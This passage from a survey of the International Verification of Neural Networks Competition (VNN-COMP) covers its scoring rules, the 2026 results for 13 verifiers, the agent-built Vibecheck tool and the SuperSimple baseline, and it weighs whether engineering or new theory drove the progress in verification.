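The competition began in 2020 without an official ranking, and α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. The organisers standardised the file formats and the hardware in 2021, then automated the evaluation in 2022. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year.

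The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines that cost about the same. In 2025 and 2026, teams could choose from three:

| Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| 64 | 256 GB | none |

In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the A10G machine and three used the one without a GPU. The machines cost the same to rent but differ in computing power, so the results reflect both the tool and its team's choice of machine.

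According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, teams also choose their own settings before the final test problems become public. But they know the benchmark sets and can tune for each one. NNV's team, for example, chooses a different sequence of methods for each set, while NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning.

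The organisers score each tool on each benchmark set as a percentage of the best tool's points, then add the percentages for all the sets, so the maximum total is 100 times the number of sets.

Scores from different years are hard to compare. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe 12 regular sets in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. There were 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum score doubled in two years. α,β-CROWN's score rose from 1,566.9 in 2025 to 2,344.0 in 2026, but its share of the maximum stayed at 98%. A tool's score also falls whenever a competitor improves on its best result for a set, even if the tool hasn't changed.

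The competition's penalty for a wrong answer rose after 2022, and the organisers dropped the bonus for speed in 2025. That year they also scored the results twice, because some counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware. Accepting violations within a tolerance of 0.000001 moved nnenum from sixth place to fifth, ahead of NNV, and reduced SobolBox's credited proofs from 1,122 to 740.

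NeuralSAT's results give a rough check on how much such changes matter. The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of its code, yet its share of the maximum score fell from 89% to 72% and its errors rose from 5 to 94. The 2026 listing may be out of date, but if it is correct, the whole difference comes from the benchmarks, the rules and the other tools.

### The 2026 results

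The time limits for the 3,373 problems in the regular track added up to 132 hours per tool.

| Tool | Main method | GPU machine | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | yes | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | several | yes | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | yes | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search | yes | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
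| NNV | star sets | yes | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes | yes | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | linear bounds | yes | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | star sets | yes | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splitting | no | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | abstract execution | yes | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | star sets | no | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | sampling | no | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
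| Agate | intervals | yes | 0 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or tied for it, on 21 of the 24 sets. It also won the extended track with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

The scoring system gives every set equal weight, however many problems it contains. Cersyve has 12 problems and safeNLP has 1,080, so one correct answer adds about 8 points on cersyve and 0.09 on safeNLP. A tool that skips a set scores zero on it, which explains Bright's low rank. On the 11 sets it entered, Bright scored 1,000.5 points, slightly more than PyRAT's 995.4.

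Wrong answers also affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP problems, but penalties for wrong answers reduced its score to zero on that set and on SoundnessBench. If those wrong answers had counted as no answer, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third.

More than half of Vibecheck's 65-point deficit came from a set of traffic-sign classifiers. No tool proved any property on that set, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. The result depended on how well each tool attacked the networks, and the quality of its bounds made little difference.

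Under the new rules for counterexamples, tools could also earn points for contradictory answers to the same problem. On an extended set with 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem earned points for both answers. This probably happened because a counterexample violated the property only within the tolerance and so couldn't refute a proof.

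Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did the year before, that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. On small networks, other methods worked just as well. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and nnenum proved all 139 true properties using star sets and no GPU. On the much larger CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88, while nnenum has no results.

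A ranking can also obscure differences in which problems each tool solves. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter published by Leiden University, found that the best verifiers complemented each other more than any one dominated. In the 2022 results for fully connected networks, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems the other could not. A user with one difficult network may therefore do better by trying several tools than by running only the winner.

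### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means a person tells an AI model what the software should do and the model writes most of the code.

Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope tuning. It also has a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which its developers call "maybe new". Nearly all its other techniques were well known.

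In its first competition, Vibecheck solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which a much larger team has developed for years. It received no penalties, but that is only weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

Vibecheck may have been fitted to familiar problems, since 15 of the 24 regular sets have names dating from 2022 to 2024 and its developers could test the tool on them throughout development. The Challenging Certified Training set is a better test because Kaulen created it for 2026. It contains 60 problems from six networks with certified training. Kaulen had previously run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs had timed out after 1,000 seconds. He chose problems of varying difficulty, including 18 of those timeouts.

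On this set, α,β-CROWN solved 38 problems, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16, so Vibecheck's lead over NeuralSAT and PyRAT wasn't limited to old benchmarks. However, Kaulen chose nearly a third of the problems because α,β-CROWN had failed on them, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to it.

The developers' experience also matters. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, and he and Wehbe also work on nnenum. They knew which methods to combine, and they could consult published algorithms and open-source verifiers. Someone new to the field might not get the same result with the same coding agent.

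Vibecheck shows that two experts with a capable coding agent can now turn published methods into a leading verifier within months. But it still depends on earlier research such as slope tuning, which was new in 2020 and without which Vibecheck would probably prove far fewer properties. Its developers haven't published a comparison with individual methods switched off, so the exact contributions of slope tuning and the new solver are unknown.

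### How far simple methods go

Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, the baseline tool, to measure how many of the competition's problems simple methods can solve. It runs a PGD attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds with auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, but it never splits a problem.

The attack alone was enough to disprove most of the false properties. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. Proofs were much harder, and SuperSimple produced only 544, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

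This gap exaggerates the value of α,β-CROWN's extra methods. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for only 16 of the regular sets. Its developer says it entered all of them, but the organisers leave a tool out of a set's results if it timed out on every problem. On those 16 sets, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, about three times as many as SuperSimple.

The lack of a GPU probably explains some of the remaining gap. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100, where the time limit averaged 100 seconds per problem. In LeCates and Wu's CPU runs, auto_LiRPA timed out on every problem with the larger of these networks, even with a 300-second limit.

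Small networks give a fairer comparison because they gain little from a GPU. The table shows the number of properties proved.

| Set | Weights | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 161 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 14 | 59 |
| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 120 | 121 |

On ACAS Xu and safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved about 2.6 times as many properties as SuperSimple, mostly through methods that SuperSimple lacks. Simple methods solve nearly all of MalBeWare, so it no longer helps distinguish good verifiers from mediocre ones.

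Agate's results suggest that splitting accounts for much of the difference on networks with few inputs. Agate uses IBP, the loosest method in this comparison, but splits the input region and processes the pieces on a GPU. It proved 85 properties on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, compared with SuperSimple's 54. It proved 162 on safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, almost exactly as many as SuperSimple, but only seven on all the other sets combined.

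### Was it engineering or theory?

Software arguably drove the progress more than new theory did. The best tools still rely on basic linear bounds from 2018 and 2019, yet verifiers have become much faster and can handle much larger networks. The ACAS Xu problems have not changed since they were first published, when verification took between seconds and days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

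These gains don't separate software from theory, though, because the hardware, the algorithms and the code all changed together. Controlled experiments from earlier sections are more informative:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly moved to a GPU, with sparse storage and row skipping | the type of bounds | 900 to 1,900 times faster on networks with ordinary training |
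| a GPU replaced one CPU core | the β-CROWN method | about 10 times faster on finished Base problems, and one more of 100 solved |
| subproblems ran in batches | tuned slopes | 2 to 9 times faster |
| the verifier tuned its slopes | batching | 5 to 50 times faster |
| β-CROWN added its multipliers | code, GPU and slope tuning | 1.4 to 1.9 times faster |
| new bounds for Jacobians | graph-based software | limits 4 to 28 times lower |

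Software accounts for the largest speedups in computing a given type of bound. Scepter's improvement on ERAN is another example, since both compute DeepPoly bounds. These speedups matter most when one round of bounds is enough to prove the property but takes too much time or memory.

A faster program helps much less on problems that need many splits, which is why β-CROWN solved only one more Base problem with the GPU. Tighter bounds can remove whole branches of the search. With untuned slopes, batching on a GPU was no faster than the older CPU verifier.

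Slope tuning is partly a mathematical advance and partly a software one. The original CROWN paper already allowed any slope between 0 and 1. Slope tuning chooses the slopes by gradient descent on the final bound, and auto_LiRPA made those gradients easy to compute. The split constraints in β-CROWN and the later cutting planes are more clearly new mathematics, because faster code could not have supplied them.

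SuperSimple's results are weaker evidence for the importance of theory than they first appear. SuperSimple already includes slope tuning, and it lacks branch and bound, which is older than CROWN. Its deficit therefore reflects its lack of branch and bound as well as newer mathematics, better hardware and years of software work.

New methods can also solve problems that look like engineering ones, such as a lack of memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) presents CoVeNN, which divides a verification problem into smaller ones. CoVeNN makes assumptions about the values passing between parts of a network, uses an existing verifier on each part, and refines the assumptions when they are too loose. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times more problems than leading verifiers. The size of that gain depends on the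 choice of networks, but CoVeNN achieved it without replacing the underlying verifier.

The claim about engineering therefore holds for the speed of each bound and for much of the growth in network size, but not for hard problems that need many splits. On those problems, tighter bounds made the larger difference in the available experiments. The researchers who developed the methods ran most of these experiments, which date mostly from 2020 and 2021 and cover only a few small networks.

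A better test would be to run each year's winning code on the same machine and the same problems, then repeat the runs with individual methods switched off. The competition doesn't do this yet, but Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmark sets to track progress from year to year.
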